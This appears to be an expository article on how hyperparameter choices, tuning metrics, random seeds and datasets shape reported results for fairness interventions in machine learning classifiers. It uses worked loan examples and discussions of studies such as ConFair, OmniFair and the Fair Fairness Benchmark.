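# Hyperparameter Tuning and Metric Selection in the Evaluation of Fairness Interventions

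## Fairness interventions, their settings and how those settings are chosen

A fairness intervention changes a machine learning model's data, training or outputs so that the model treats groups of people more equally. The groups are usually defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. The model is usually a binary classifier, which sorts people into two classes, such as those likely to repay a loan and those likely to default. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on such interventions.

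Applying a fairness intervention requires choosing hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts. Some are ordinary, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Others are specific to the intervention, most importantly the intervention factor, which controls how strongly it acts. A configuration is a full set of hyperparameter choices and the resulting model. Researchers train many configurations and keep the one that scores best, often on the same fairness metric that they later report.

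### Measuring the gap between two groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the model on 1,000 past borrowers whose records were not used in training, comparing the model's decisions with whether each borrower repaid. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 480 | 80 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 384 | 56 |
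| Defaulted | 320 | 120 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 64 | 18 |
| All approvals | 448 | 74 |

The selection rate (SR) is the share of a group that the model approves, 56% in A and 37% in B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers it approves, 80% in A and 70% in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves, 20% in A and 15% in B. Four common fairness metrics combine these rates.

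| Metric | Formula | Loan model | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | SR(B) / SR(A) | 0.37 / 0.56 = 0.66 | 1 |
| Demographic parity difference | SR(A) − SR(B), ignoring the sign | 0.19 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | the larger of TPR(A) − TPR(B) and FPR(A) − FPR(B), ignoring signs | larger of 0.10 and 0.05 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [FPR(B) − FPR(A) + TPR(B) − TPR(A)] | ½ × (−0.05 − 0.10) = −0.075 | 0 |

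The disparate impact ratio and the demographic parity difference depend only on the model's decisions. The two odds metrics also depend on who repaid, so using them can reverse which model looks fairer. A perfect model would approve only the people who repay, and all of them, who make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its equalized odds difference would be 0, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.20, slightly worse than that of the flawed model in the table.

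Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticize demographic parity for this and add that a bank could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. The argument for demographic parity is that if past injustice affected who could repay, a metric based on recorded outcomes perpetuates that injustice. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2024), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, therefore describe equalized odds as preserving the status quo. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows graphically that a classifier can satisfy both metrics only if the groups have equal base rates (here, equal repayment rates) or the classifier is random. A configuration chosen for one metric will therefore often be mediocre on another.

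Small differences in definition also change the result. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the two equalized odds gaps together, which would give the loan model 0.15 where the table has 0.10. The average odds difference keeps the sign of each gap, so a true positive gap of 0.10 favouring A and a false positive gap of 0.10 favouring B cancel to zero. The first version of AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) built at IBM, offered a choice of more than 71 bias metrics.

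### Before, during and after training

Pre-processing methods change the training data because, according to the survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), fairer training data should yield a less discriminatory model. Reweighing, for example, makes some training records count more than others. Each record's weight is the share of all people with that record's outcome, divided by the share of its own group with that outcome. If the bank's training data have the same repayment rates as the table, 56% of all borrowers repaid but only 40% of group B did, so a repaying member of B gets a weight of 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4, and a defaulting member gets 0.44 / 0.60 = 0.73. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 56%, so the training data no longer contain a link between group and outcome.

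This basic version has no setting to tune because the data determine the weights. Yang and Meliou (2023), in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*, add one in a method named ConFair. It starts from the same weights and adds an amount α, called the intervention factor, to the weights of records typical of their subgroup, such as members of the disadvantaged group with good outcomes. With α = 0.5, a typical member of B who repaid would count 1.9 times instead of 1.4.

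In-processing methods change the training itself. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest loss, a number that sums up its prediction errors. An in-processing method can add a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap between the groups' average predicted scores

Here λ is the intervention factor. When λ = 0, there is no penalty and training is ordinary. As λ grows, training trades accuracy for a smaller gap. A very large λ can produce a useless model, such as one that approves everybody and therefore has no gap.

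Post-processing methods change how a trained model's outputs are used, without changing the model. Most classifiers produce a score, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. One fixed threshold per group is enough to equalise only the true positive rates. To equalise the false positive rates as well, the bank may have to decide some borderline cases at random, with a set probability, because the two groups' curves of true against false positive rates may not cross at a useful point. Their procedure computes the thresholds directly. A bank that wanted a milder correction could instead choose an amount d by which to lower B's threshold, and d would be the intervention factor.

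Which kind of intervention is possible often depends on access to the data and the model. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) recommends pre-processing for people who have the training data but perhaps not the model, and in-processing for people who can access the model during training. Post-processing requires neither the training data nor access to the model during training, but group-specific thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides.

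### Splits, folds, seeds and grids

A model can score well on the records it was trained on and badly on new ones, so researchers split their data into three parts. They train each configuration on the training set, compare configurations on the validation set, and measure the chosen one on the test set, which should not be used before then. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) explain in *FairPrep* that choosing settings based on test outcomes uses information no real user would have. For example, a bank choosing its settings does not know whether future applicants will repay. Schelter, He and colleagues also inspected the code of an earlier benchmark of fairness interventions, by Friedler and colleagues, and found that it selected hyperparameters on the test set.

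A single validation set may be small or unrepresentative, so cross-validation uses several. The researcher divides the data outside the test set into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The average of the k scores is the configuration's score, and their spread gives some idea of how reliable that average is.

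Results also depend on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines which records go into which split and, for many models, the parameter values from which training starts. Researchers can fix the seed to make a run repeatable, and repeat the run with different seeds to see how much the result varies by chance.

Grid search is the simplest way to produce configurations. The researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. Five intervention factors, four learning rates and three model sizes make 60 configurations, and five-fold cross-validation then requires 300 training runs.

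### From a list of configurations to a reported number

Suppose an analyst at the bank uses the penalty method. She tries three values of λ and two levels of regularisation, a separate penalty that discourages needlessly complex models, so her grid has six configurations. She trains all six on the training set and scores them on the validation set, which here is the 1,000 borrowers above. Configuration 1, with λ = 0, is the loan model already described. The other figures are invented for this example.

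| Configuration | λ | Regularisation | Validation accuracy | Validation disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | weak | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | weak | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | weak | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | strong | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | strong | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | strong | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Which configuration she picks depends on the tuning metric. If she tunes on accuracy, she picks configuration 1. If she tunes on the disparate impact ratio, she picks configuration 6. If she wants the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8, she picks configuration 5. (The 0.8 threshold echoes the "four-fifths rule", which Weerts and colleagues warn applies only to a very narrow part of US labour law.) The same data and method therefore produce three different "results" before the test set is used.

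Suppose she chooses configuration 6, runs it once on the test set and finds a ratio of 0.89. This test-set ratio is the reported metric, so 0.89 is the number that belongs in her report. The configuration's validation ratio of 0.97 was the best of the six partly because it happened to suit the validation borrowers. Selection bias from tuning is the amount by which such a winning score overstates how well the configuration does on new data.

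Published work follows the same steps. Yang and Meliou used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They searched automatically for the α that brought the disparate impact ratio, their tuning metric, closest to 1 on the validation set. They then reported the same ratio on the test set, along with the average odds difference and a measure of accuracy. They repeated the process 20 times and averaged the results.

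The analyst could also present several configurations instead of picking one. Configuration 2 beats configuration 4 on both accuracy and fairness, and configuration 5 beats configuration 3, so there is no reason to use 3 or 4 if only those two scores matter. Configurations 1, 2, 5 and 6 form the Pareto front, meaning that no other configuration beats any of them on both scores. The front shows how much accuracy is lost as fairness improves. Moving from configuration 1 to 2 lowers accuracy by one point and raises the ratio by 0.12, while moving from 5 to 6 lowers accuracy by four points and raises the ratio by 0.13. Weerts and colleagues prefer searches that return the whole front, since people's views of an acceptable trade-off may change. They acknowledge that a fixed constraint makes the search much simpler and its result much easier to communicate.

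### The benchmark datasets and their small groups

Most experiments on fairness interventions use a handful of public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed conference and workshop articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites an estimate that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets.

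The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, 16,192 of them for women. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, point out that $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so only about one woman in nine counts as a positive case. They rebuilt the dataset with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that accuracy, the size of fairness gaps and the effect of interventions varied substantially with the cut-off.

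The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict re-arrest within two years. Re-arrest reflects policing as well as offending. After the usual cleaning, the dataset has 6,172 people, of whom 3,175 are Black, 2,103 are white and 1,175 are women. Researchers often exclude smaller groups from the analysis. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020), for example, mentions only 31 people of Asian descent and, like other research, keeps only the Black and white defendants.

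German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975. Many studies use it to compare men and women, although Fabris and colleagues explain that nobody can recover the customers' sex, because one code covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. Age is the usable attribute, and Le Quy and colleagues count 190 customers aged 25 or under. A 15% test set would contain about 28 of them, of whom about 16 were good credit risks. Changing the decision for one of those 16 moves the group's true positive rate by about six percentage points. If the true rate were 70%, the measured rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is larger than the loan model's equalized odds difference.

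Ding and colleagues built larger replacements from the American Community Survey, an annual US census survey. Their five tasks concern income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time, and the nationwide versions for 2018 have between 620,937 and 3,236,107 records. Even a large dataset can contain few people for estimating one group's rates. One of Yang and Meliou's samples from the survey, for a health insurance task, has 250,847 records, but only 7.3% belong to African Americans, and 9.3% of those have the positive label. A 15% test set leaves roughly 255 people for estimating that group's true positive rate.

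On data like these, we need to measure how much a fairness intervention's settings change its result, and how much choosing those settings by the reported metric distorts that result.

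## How a small change in intervention strength alters the result on one dataset

Yang and Meliou designed ConFair, a reweighing method with one number that controls its strength. They report a dataset on which it did worse than a simpler method, apparently because that number was slightly off.

Ordinary reweighing gives every record in a subgroup the same weight, including outliers and errors. Yang and Meliou argue that this can amplify noise and distort training, so ConFair adds its extra weight only to typical records.

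### How ConFair finds typical records and adds weight

ConFair splits the training data into four parts by group and outcome. For the bank, these are the repayers and defaulters in group A and the repayers and defaulters in group B. Within each part, it estimates how crowded the area around each record is and keeps the records in the densest areas. From these it derives conformance constraints, which are ranges that a weighted sum of numerical attributes has to stay within. An invented constraint for group B's repayers, with amounts in thousands of dollars, might be:

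8 ≤ 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt ≤ 14

A borrower with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 12 and meets the constraint, while one with an income of 90 and no debt scores 45 and does not. A record conforms if it meets all the constraints for its part. Without the density step, scattered records widen the ranges so much that almost every record conforms, and Yang and Meliou found that ConFair then improved the disparate impact ratio less.

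Two intervention factors set how much weight the conforming records gain. The minority factor applies to members of the disadvantaged group with good outcomes, and the majority factor to members of the advantaged group with bad outcomes. With a minority factor of 0.5 and a majority factor of 0.25, the bank's conforming records would have these weights:

| Part of the training data | Weight from reweighing | Added by ConFair | Final weight |
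|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, repaid | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Group A, repaid | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1.35 |

The minority factor pushes the model to approve more people who resemble group B's typical repayers, which raises B's selection rate. The majority factor pushes it to refuse more people who resemble group A's typical defaulters, which lowers A's selection rate. Both changes raise the disparate impact ratio. To reduce the number of good applicants refused in group B, an analyst could use the minority factor alone.

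### The search for the minority factor

Yang and Meliou searched only for the minority factor and set the majority factor to half its value. For each candidate value, they reweighted the training data, trained a model and checked how close the validation ratio came to 1.

They did this on seven datasets, with the same 70/15/15 split and 20 repetitions. They left out Adult and COMPAS, which have at most two numerical attributes from which to derive constraints.

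| Dataset | Records | Task | Group treated as the minority | Its share of records | Positive labels within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 15,675 | High hospital use | Non-White | 61.6% | 11.4% |
| LSAC | 24,479 | Passing the bar exam | African American | 7.7% | 56.6% |
| Credit | 120,269 | Serious payment delay | Under 35 | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| ACSP | 86,600 | Private health insurance | African American | 9.2% | 48.3% |
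| ACSH | 250,847 | Health insurance | African American | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| ACSE | 250,847 | Employment | African American | 7.3% | 39.3% |
| ACSI | 250,847 | Income relative to the poverty line | African American | 7.3% | 40.2% |

The "minority" group in MEPS makes up most of the dataset, because Yang and Meliou use the term for a group that is rare either in the data or among the positive labels.

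They trained logistic regression and XGBoost models on each dataset. Logistic regression adds up the attributes with fixed weights and turns the sum into a probability, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their fairness score was the smaller of the disparate impact ratio and its inverse, so a ratio of 1.25 counts as 0.80. A factor that is too high therefore lowers the score as much as one that is too low.

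### The health insurance dataset

With XGBoost, ConFair clearly beat ordinary reweighing on the disparate impact ratio on four of the seven datasets. It did worse than reweighing on ACSH, but did better on that dataset when the model was logistic regression.

Yang and Meliou attribute the loss to ACSH's high sensitivity to the intervention factors. Tuning gave a minority factor of 0.028, while they put the optimum at 0.03. Ordinary reweighing has no such factor, so it can't be mistuned in this way.

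Raising the intervention strength from 0.028 to 0.030 barely changes the training weights. It adds 0.002 to the weight of each conforming minority record with a positive label and 0.001 to each conforming majority record with a negative label. The training set has about 175,600 records, of which roughly 1,200 are minority records with a positive label. Even if all of these conformed, and every majority record conformed and had a negative label, the change would add the weight of about 165 ordinary records, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

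With XGBoost, this small amount of extra weight might be enough to decide a comparison. Each tree splits the records at the cut-off that most improves the predictions. When two cut-offs are nearly tied, a very small change in weights can change which one is chosen and alter everything that follows. But Yang and Meliou do not report the ratio achieved by a model trained at 0.03, so their explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

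They also do not say how they knew that 0.03 was the optimum. The search on the validation data had returned 0.028, so the different value presumably came from other data, most likely the evaluation data, on which they could have tried several factors after seeing the poor result. If so, they were right to report the worse result that tuning had given them. But 0.03 would then be an optimum only in hindsight, and a bank that had to fix its factor before seeing new applicants could not have found it.

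The best factor would also be specific to one sample. A 15% test set from ACSH contains about 2,750 African Americans. If the model selected 10% of them, chance alone would give that rate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of its value. A model with a true ratio of 1 could easily score 0.94 or 1.06, and the best factor will rarely be the same for two samples of this size. Yang and Meliou's fairness score makes this worse. Two runs with ratios of 0.90 and 1.10 average 1.00 but are scored as 0.90 and 0.91, so a factor that is right on average still produces a mediocre score on a sensitive dataset.

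### Steady and erratic responses

Tuning is easier if the gap between groups shrinks steadily as the factor rises, because each trial then shows which way to adjust it. Yang and Meliou claim that ConFair has this property. They trained logistic regression models on MEPS and LSAC with a range of minority factors, keeping the majority factor at 0, and plotted each group's selection rate and error rates. The two groups' rates moved closer to each other until they met.

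This is good evidence for those two datasets and that kind of model, but it does not cover XGBoost on ACSH, where the problem occurred. A steady response can also be steep. If the ratio climbs from 0.8 to 1.2 over a short range of factors, a search can find the right value on the validation set, but a slight mismatch with new data will still change the ratio substantially.

Yang and Meliou contrast ConFair with OmniFair, which lets users choose a fairness constraint and works with any learning algorithm. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) prove a monotonicity property of OmniFair's trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and use it to make the search efficient. In Yang and Meliou's tests on MEPS and LSAC, however, the gap in selection rates moved erratically as they changed OmniFair's parameter. When they asked for equal error rates instead, most settings gave the minority group an error rate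 of 1. A false negative rate of 1 means the model rejects every qualified member of the group, and a false positive rate of 1 means it approves every unqualified member.

Yang and Meliou blame the way OmniFair raises the weights of all records in a group, including noisy ones, and adjusts them according to the model's output. The theorem and the plots need not contradict each other, because such a proof may hold for the best possible model at each setting, while real training finds only an approximation. This too is an inference. Yang and Meliou also tested their own variant of OmniFair, adapted to the disparate impact ratio, against a method they had designed, so an independent test would be more convincing.

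With logistic regression on LSAC and ACSP, OmniFair scored high on both fairness metrics because its models predicted the same class for everyone, which leaves no gap between groups but makes the predictions useless. Yang and Meliou could detect this because they also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model classifies correctly. A model that always predicts one class gets 100% of that class right and 0% of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem, since a model that predicted low hospital use for everyone in MEPS would be correct for 88.6% of the non-White patients.

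The right factor also depends on the model. When Yang and Meliou trained XGBoost with weights calibrated for logistic regression, and vice versa, ConFair's gains were smaller but mostly remained. OmniFair did not improve fairness for XGBoost on four datasets, including ACSH.

### People near the decision threshold

A slightly stronger intervention can reverse the decision for everyone whose score is just below the decision threshold, while leaving decisions far from the threshold unchanged. Suppose a higher minority factor raises every minority applicant's log-odds by 0.1, where log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p) and p is the predicted probability. If the threshold is 0.5, every minority applicant whose probability was between 0.475 and 0.5 moves from refusal to approval. This may affect many people, because applicants in survey data with broad categories often share the same attributes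 and so the same score, and a decision tree gives one score to everyone who ends up in the same branch.

The effect of a few reversed decisions on the reported result depends on the metric and the selection rates. The table below shows what happens when ten more minority applicants cross the threshold, first where few people are selected and then where most are.

| | Minority selected | Majority selected | Disparate impact ratio | Demographic parity difference |
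|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rates, before | 100 of 1,000 | 1,250 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.025 |
| Low rates, after | 110 of 1,000 | 1,250 of 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| High rates, before | 600 of 1,000 | 7,500 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.150 |
| High rates, after | 610 of 1,000 | 7,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.140 |

The ten decisions raise the minority's selection rate by one percentage point, which changes the difference by 0.010 in both cases. The ratio divides by the majority's selection rate, so it rises by 0.01 / 0.125 = 0.08 when selection rates are low and by 0.01 / 0.75 ≈ 0.013 when they are high.

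At low selection rates, closing 40% of the original gap will therefore look like a large gain in a study that reports the ratio and a small one in a study that reports the difference. Accuracy will barely change, since ten decisions among 11,000 applicants can move it by at most 0.09 percentage points. ConFair's majority factor adds to the effect. If 50 majority applicants also drop below the threshold, the majority selection rate falls to 12% and the ratio rises further, to 0.92.

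### How group size and base rate set the strength of reweighing

Even reweighing without an adjustable factor has a stronger effect on some datasets than on others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this with simulated medical data, in which a positive prediction means the model identifies someone as having a condition. They generated data for 10,000 people at a time, trained models on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000. They varied one group's size and how common the condition was in it, and repeated the whole simulation 3,000 times.

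For a logistic regression that includes group membership as an attribute, they show that reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by a fixed amount:

shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

Suppose 20% of people belong to a group in which 13.5% have the condition, and the rate among everyone else is 10%. The overall rate is then 10.7%, and the smaller group's shift in log-odds is −2.12 − (−1.86) = −0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, members of this group with predicted probabilities between 0.50 and about 0.56 are no longer identified as having the condition. When the group with the higher rate was instead the majority, the shift was only −0.07, because a large group's rate is already close to the overall rate. The formula is exact only in large samples and for a model of the right form.

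In the simulations, the model's miss rate for the smaller group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. For a majority with the higher rate, the miss rate rose by only 2.0 points. The increase also depended on how many people scored near the threshold. With two groups of equal size, a similar shift raised the miss rate by 3.6 points in one simulated condition and by 5.3 points in another, where more of the affected group's true cases had scores close to the threshold.

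All this counted as progress on the usual fairness metrics. The disparate impact ratio between the less and the more often identified group, calculated from the selection rates that Ionescu and colleagues report, rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The gap in miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more people in the smaller group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Reweighing overcorrected a decision tree that had almost no gap in miss rates beforehand, creating one of 4.3 points to the smaller group's disadvantage.

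The simulations assume that the recorded diagnoses are correct. If doctors had underdiagnosed the smaller group, its recorded rate might be too low, and reweighing could correct an error instead of causing one. The simulated attributes were also unrelated to group membership, which is rarely true of real data. Still, the formula helps explain why a factor tuned on one dataset does not carry over to another. ConFair adds its factors to these reweighing weights, so the same minority factor starts from a different shift on each dataset.

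### Sensitivity in other interventions

Interventions that add a penalty during training also give stable results over some ranges of strength and unstable results over others. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalize the distance between the two groups' distributions of predicted scores. They measure it with the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Their training loss has two adjustable weights, one for the fairness penalty and one for ordinary regularization.

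The experiments on Adult tested many combinations of the fairness weight and the regularisation weight. Raising the fairness weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the demographic parity difference from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points, but raising it further to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse. A grid of only 0.01 and 0.1 would have skipped the best value and made the method look less effective than it can be. The regularisation weight mattered much less, since a 10,000-fold increase reduced the difference only from 7.2 to 4.2 points.

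Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off as smooth, and it is smoother than ConFair's on ACSH. They saw large effects after multiplying the fairness weight by two or five, whereas the two ConFair factors differ by 7%. However, Liu and colleagues' heatmaps do not rule out sharper changes between grid points.

The bandwidth of the divergence estimate, which determines how close two scores must be to count as similar, is a less prominent setting but had a more drastic effect. At a bandwidth of 2, accuracy on Adult was 76.9% and the demographic parity difference was 12.8 points. At bandwidths of 0.5 and 1, the difference was only 4.3 and 3.4 points, but accuracy fell to 24.8%. At these two settings, training seems to have pushed almost everyone over the threshold for a high-income prediction, a failure closer to OmniFair's. About 24.8% of people in this version of Adult are high earners, so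 a model that predicted a high income for everyone would have this accuracy. Liu and colleagues call the small gaps misleading and attribute them to a nearly random classifier, but the models still ranked people well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 85%, where random guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the method is not hypersensitive to the bandwidth within a reasonable range. Their accuracy results support this better than their fairness results do. At bandwidths of 5, 10 and 20, the fairness gap was between 19 and 22 points, larger than the 16.5 points for the network without any fairness penalty in their main comparison. Another of their experiments, on the same dataset with the same type of divergence estimate and a bandwidth of 1, gave an accuracy of 84.7%. That result is hard to reconcile with the collapse, so the collapse is better evidence that the method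 can fail this way than of the exact bandwidth at which it fails.

The problem is not confined to classifiers. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, adapt a model that writes reports on medical images. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the patient's race, age group and gender from the model's internal state, and a penalty discourages the model from keeping that information. Each attribute has its own weight, and the researchers used a different set for each dataset:

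| Dataset | Race weight | Age weight | Gender weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| PadChest (chest X-rays) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The race weight is 0 for two datasets because the researchers analysed only age and gender in them. They based the MIMIC-CXR weights on the size of the gaps in an existing model, giving the largest penalty to the attribute with the largest gap.

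Changing the weights considerably altered fairness scores in one MIMIC-CXR comparison by Bhosale and colleagues, although they report that such changes have only marginal effects. Their fairness score divides a model's overall quality by 1 plus the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. When they raised the weight for race from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight for age from 0.6 to 0.2, the race score for one measure of clinical correctness doubled from 2.77 to 5.62. The gender score rose from 18.98 to 22.45, although its weight had not changed.

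Part of this comes from the formula, which magnifies small gaps much as the disparate impact ratio magnifies changes at low selection rates. If overall quality stayed near 28.5, its level in the main experiment, the rise in the gender score would require the gap to shrink by only about a quarter of a point. The rise in the race score would require the gap to shrink much more, from roughly 9 points to 4. Even that change may be partly due to chance. Bhosale and colleagues warn that their fairness scores vary widely when they resample the test data, because each score depends on the two most extreme groups and some groups are small. In one of their MIMIC-CXR analyses, only 51 test samples came from Hispanic patients.

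## How model settings, random seeds and datasets change the ranking of methods

Settings that aren't specific to fairness can also change fairness scores. A neural network learns from batches of records and adjusts its internal weights after each batch. The batch size, the learning rate and the architecture (the number and size of the network's layers) all affect how the model treats each group. If they affect some fairness interventions more than others, two comparisons that use different settings can rank different interventions first.

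### A benchmark with one setting per dataset

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, built the Fair Fairness Benchmark to remove differences in set-up between studies. In the papers they checked, the reported accuracy on Adult varied by 17 percentage points, which they blame on inconsistent data preparation and splitting. Their benchmark prepares all datasets in the same way and compares ordinary training with seven in-processing methods:

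| Method | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| DiffDP | A penalty on the gap in positive predictions |
| DiffEOpp | A penalty on the gap in true positive rates |
| DiffEOdd | A penalty on the gaps in true and false positive rates |
| PRemover | A penalty on mutual information, which measures how much the predictions reveal about group membership |
| HSIC | A penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and group, estimated from pairs of records |
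| AdvDebias | A second model, the adversary, that tries to guess the group from the predictions while the main model learns to prevent this |
| LAFTR | An adversary that tries to guess the group from a compressed representation of the data, which the main model uses for its predictions |

Han and colleagues combined results across datasets by dividing each method's accuracy and fairness scores by those of ordinary training and plotting them together. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, particularly on tabular data. AdvDebias's results showed no consistent pattern, and changing its intervention factor did not reliably control them.

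The benchmark uses many intervention factors, including 15 for HSIC and 10 for LAFTR, but only one batch size per dataset and one learning rate throughout. One appendix gives this learning rate as 0.001 and another as 0.01.

### Seven settings instead of one

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, ran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets with seven settings for each. The batch sizes depended on the dataset:

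| Setting | Batch size: German, COMPAS | Batch size: Adult, Bank Marketing | Batch size: KDD Census, ACS Income, ACS Employment | Learning rate | Units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| Small network | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 64 |
| Deep network | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 512, 256, 256, 64 |
| Small batches | 8 | 128 | 512 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
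| Small batches, low rate | 8 | 128 | 512 | 0.001 | 512, 256 |
| Large batches | 128 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| Large batches, high rate | 128 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.1 | 512, 256 |

With three intervention factors per method, there are 1,029 combinations of method, dataset, setting and factor. The study repeated the training with different random seeds and recorded accuracy and fairness after 150 epochs.

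On Adult, HSIC had the best trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity at the benchmark's setting. At other settings, PRemover and DiffDP did equally well or better. No method won consistently, so HSIC's first place depended partly on the benchmark's choice of setting.

Using large batches together with a high learning rate changed the ranking most. Most methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, meaning their training never settled on a good model. AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, achieved good fairness scores. Ganesh and colleagues consider this setting relevant where fast training matters more than performance, such as on devices with little computing power.

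They do not explain why these two methods performed better. At a batch size of 4,096, one pass through the 45,222 records in the benchmark's version of Adult takes 12 weight updates, compared with 354 at a batch size of 128, and the high learning rate makes each update much larger. Both methods use an adversary, but the experiment does not show whether that helped. Their good fairness scores could also be as uninformative as OmniFair's on LSAC and ACSP, so they need to be checked against accuracy.

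### Why rankings change between datasets

HSIC was not the clear winner on German and COMPAS, even at the default setting. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the small batches used for these small datasets. HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, and its usual estimate from a batch of n records is:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K contains the similarity between every pair of predictions, L contains the similarity between every pair of group memberships, and H subtracts the averages. A batch of 1,024 has 523,776 pairs, while a batch of 32 has 496. In the German dataset, a batch of 32 contains about six customers aged 25 or under.

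When similarity is measured as the product of two values, the simplest choice, HSIC equals the squared covariance between prediction and group. Even if prediction and group are unrelated, their covariance in a batch differs from zero by chance, and squaring makes every such error a positive penalty. This false penalty is on average about 33 times as large for a batch of 32 as for a batch of 1,024.

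The explanation is plausible, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test it separately. DiffDP also estimates a gap from each batch, so small batches should make its penalty noisy too. The explanation therefore only works if small batches harm HSIC more than its rivals. The paper's runs with batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128 on the same dataset, German, could help settle this, but the paper plots them without analysing HSIC's rank.

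LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but surprisingly well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that one-hot encoding is the reason. It replaces a column of categories with one column per category, so an occupation column with 40 possible values becomes 40 columns of zeros and ones. LAFTR has to compress all these columns into a useful representation, which may be harder when there are many of them. They say COMPAS has the fewest categorical attributes and the smallest input.

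This explanation is also conjecture, and it conflicts with the benchmark's description of the data. Han and colleagues list 405 input columns for COMPAS after encoding, compared with 58 for German, 62 for Bank Marketing and 101 for Adult. They also list as many categorical attributes for Adult as for COMPAS. Either the table or the explanation must be wrong. Training LAFTR on the same dataset with two different encodings would test the explanation directly.

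Pooling the datasets hid both patterns. Most of the benchmark's datasets are large and use large batches, so HSIC's weaker results on two small datasets had little effect on the overall results. A bank with 1,000 customer records would learn more from the result on the German dataset than from the average.

### How close the methods come after tuning

Ganesh and colleagues then kept only each method's Pareto front across all settings, intervention factors and seeds. On almost every dataset, several methods were competitive, including DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC on Adult and all seven methods on German.

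They judge this from plots and do not calculate how far apart the fronts are. Methods that are competitive overall can also offer different trade-offs. On Adult, COMPAS and KDD Census, accuracy clearly fell as demographic parity improved, and different methods occupied different parts of the curve. An analyst who needs a very small demographic parity gap may therefore have fewer good options than the overall comparison suggests. Selecting the best of many runs also makes every method look better than it is, and this effect is probably largest for a method whose results vary widely between runs.

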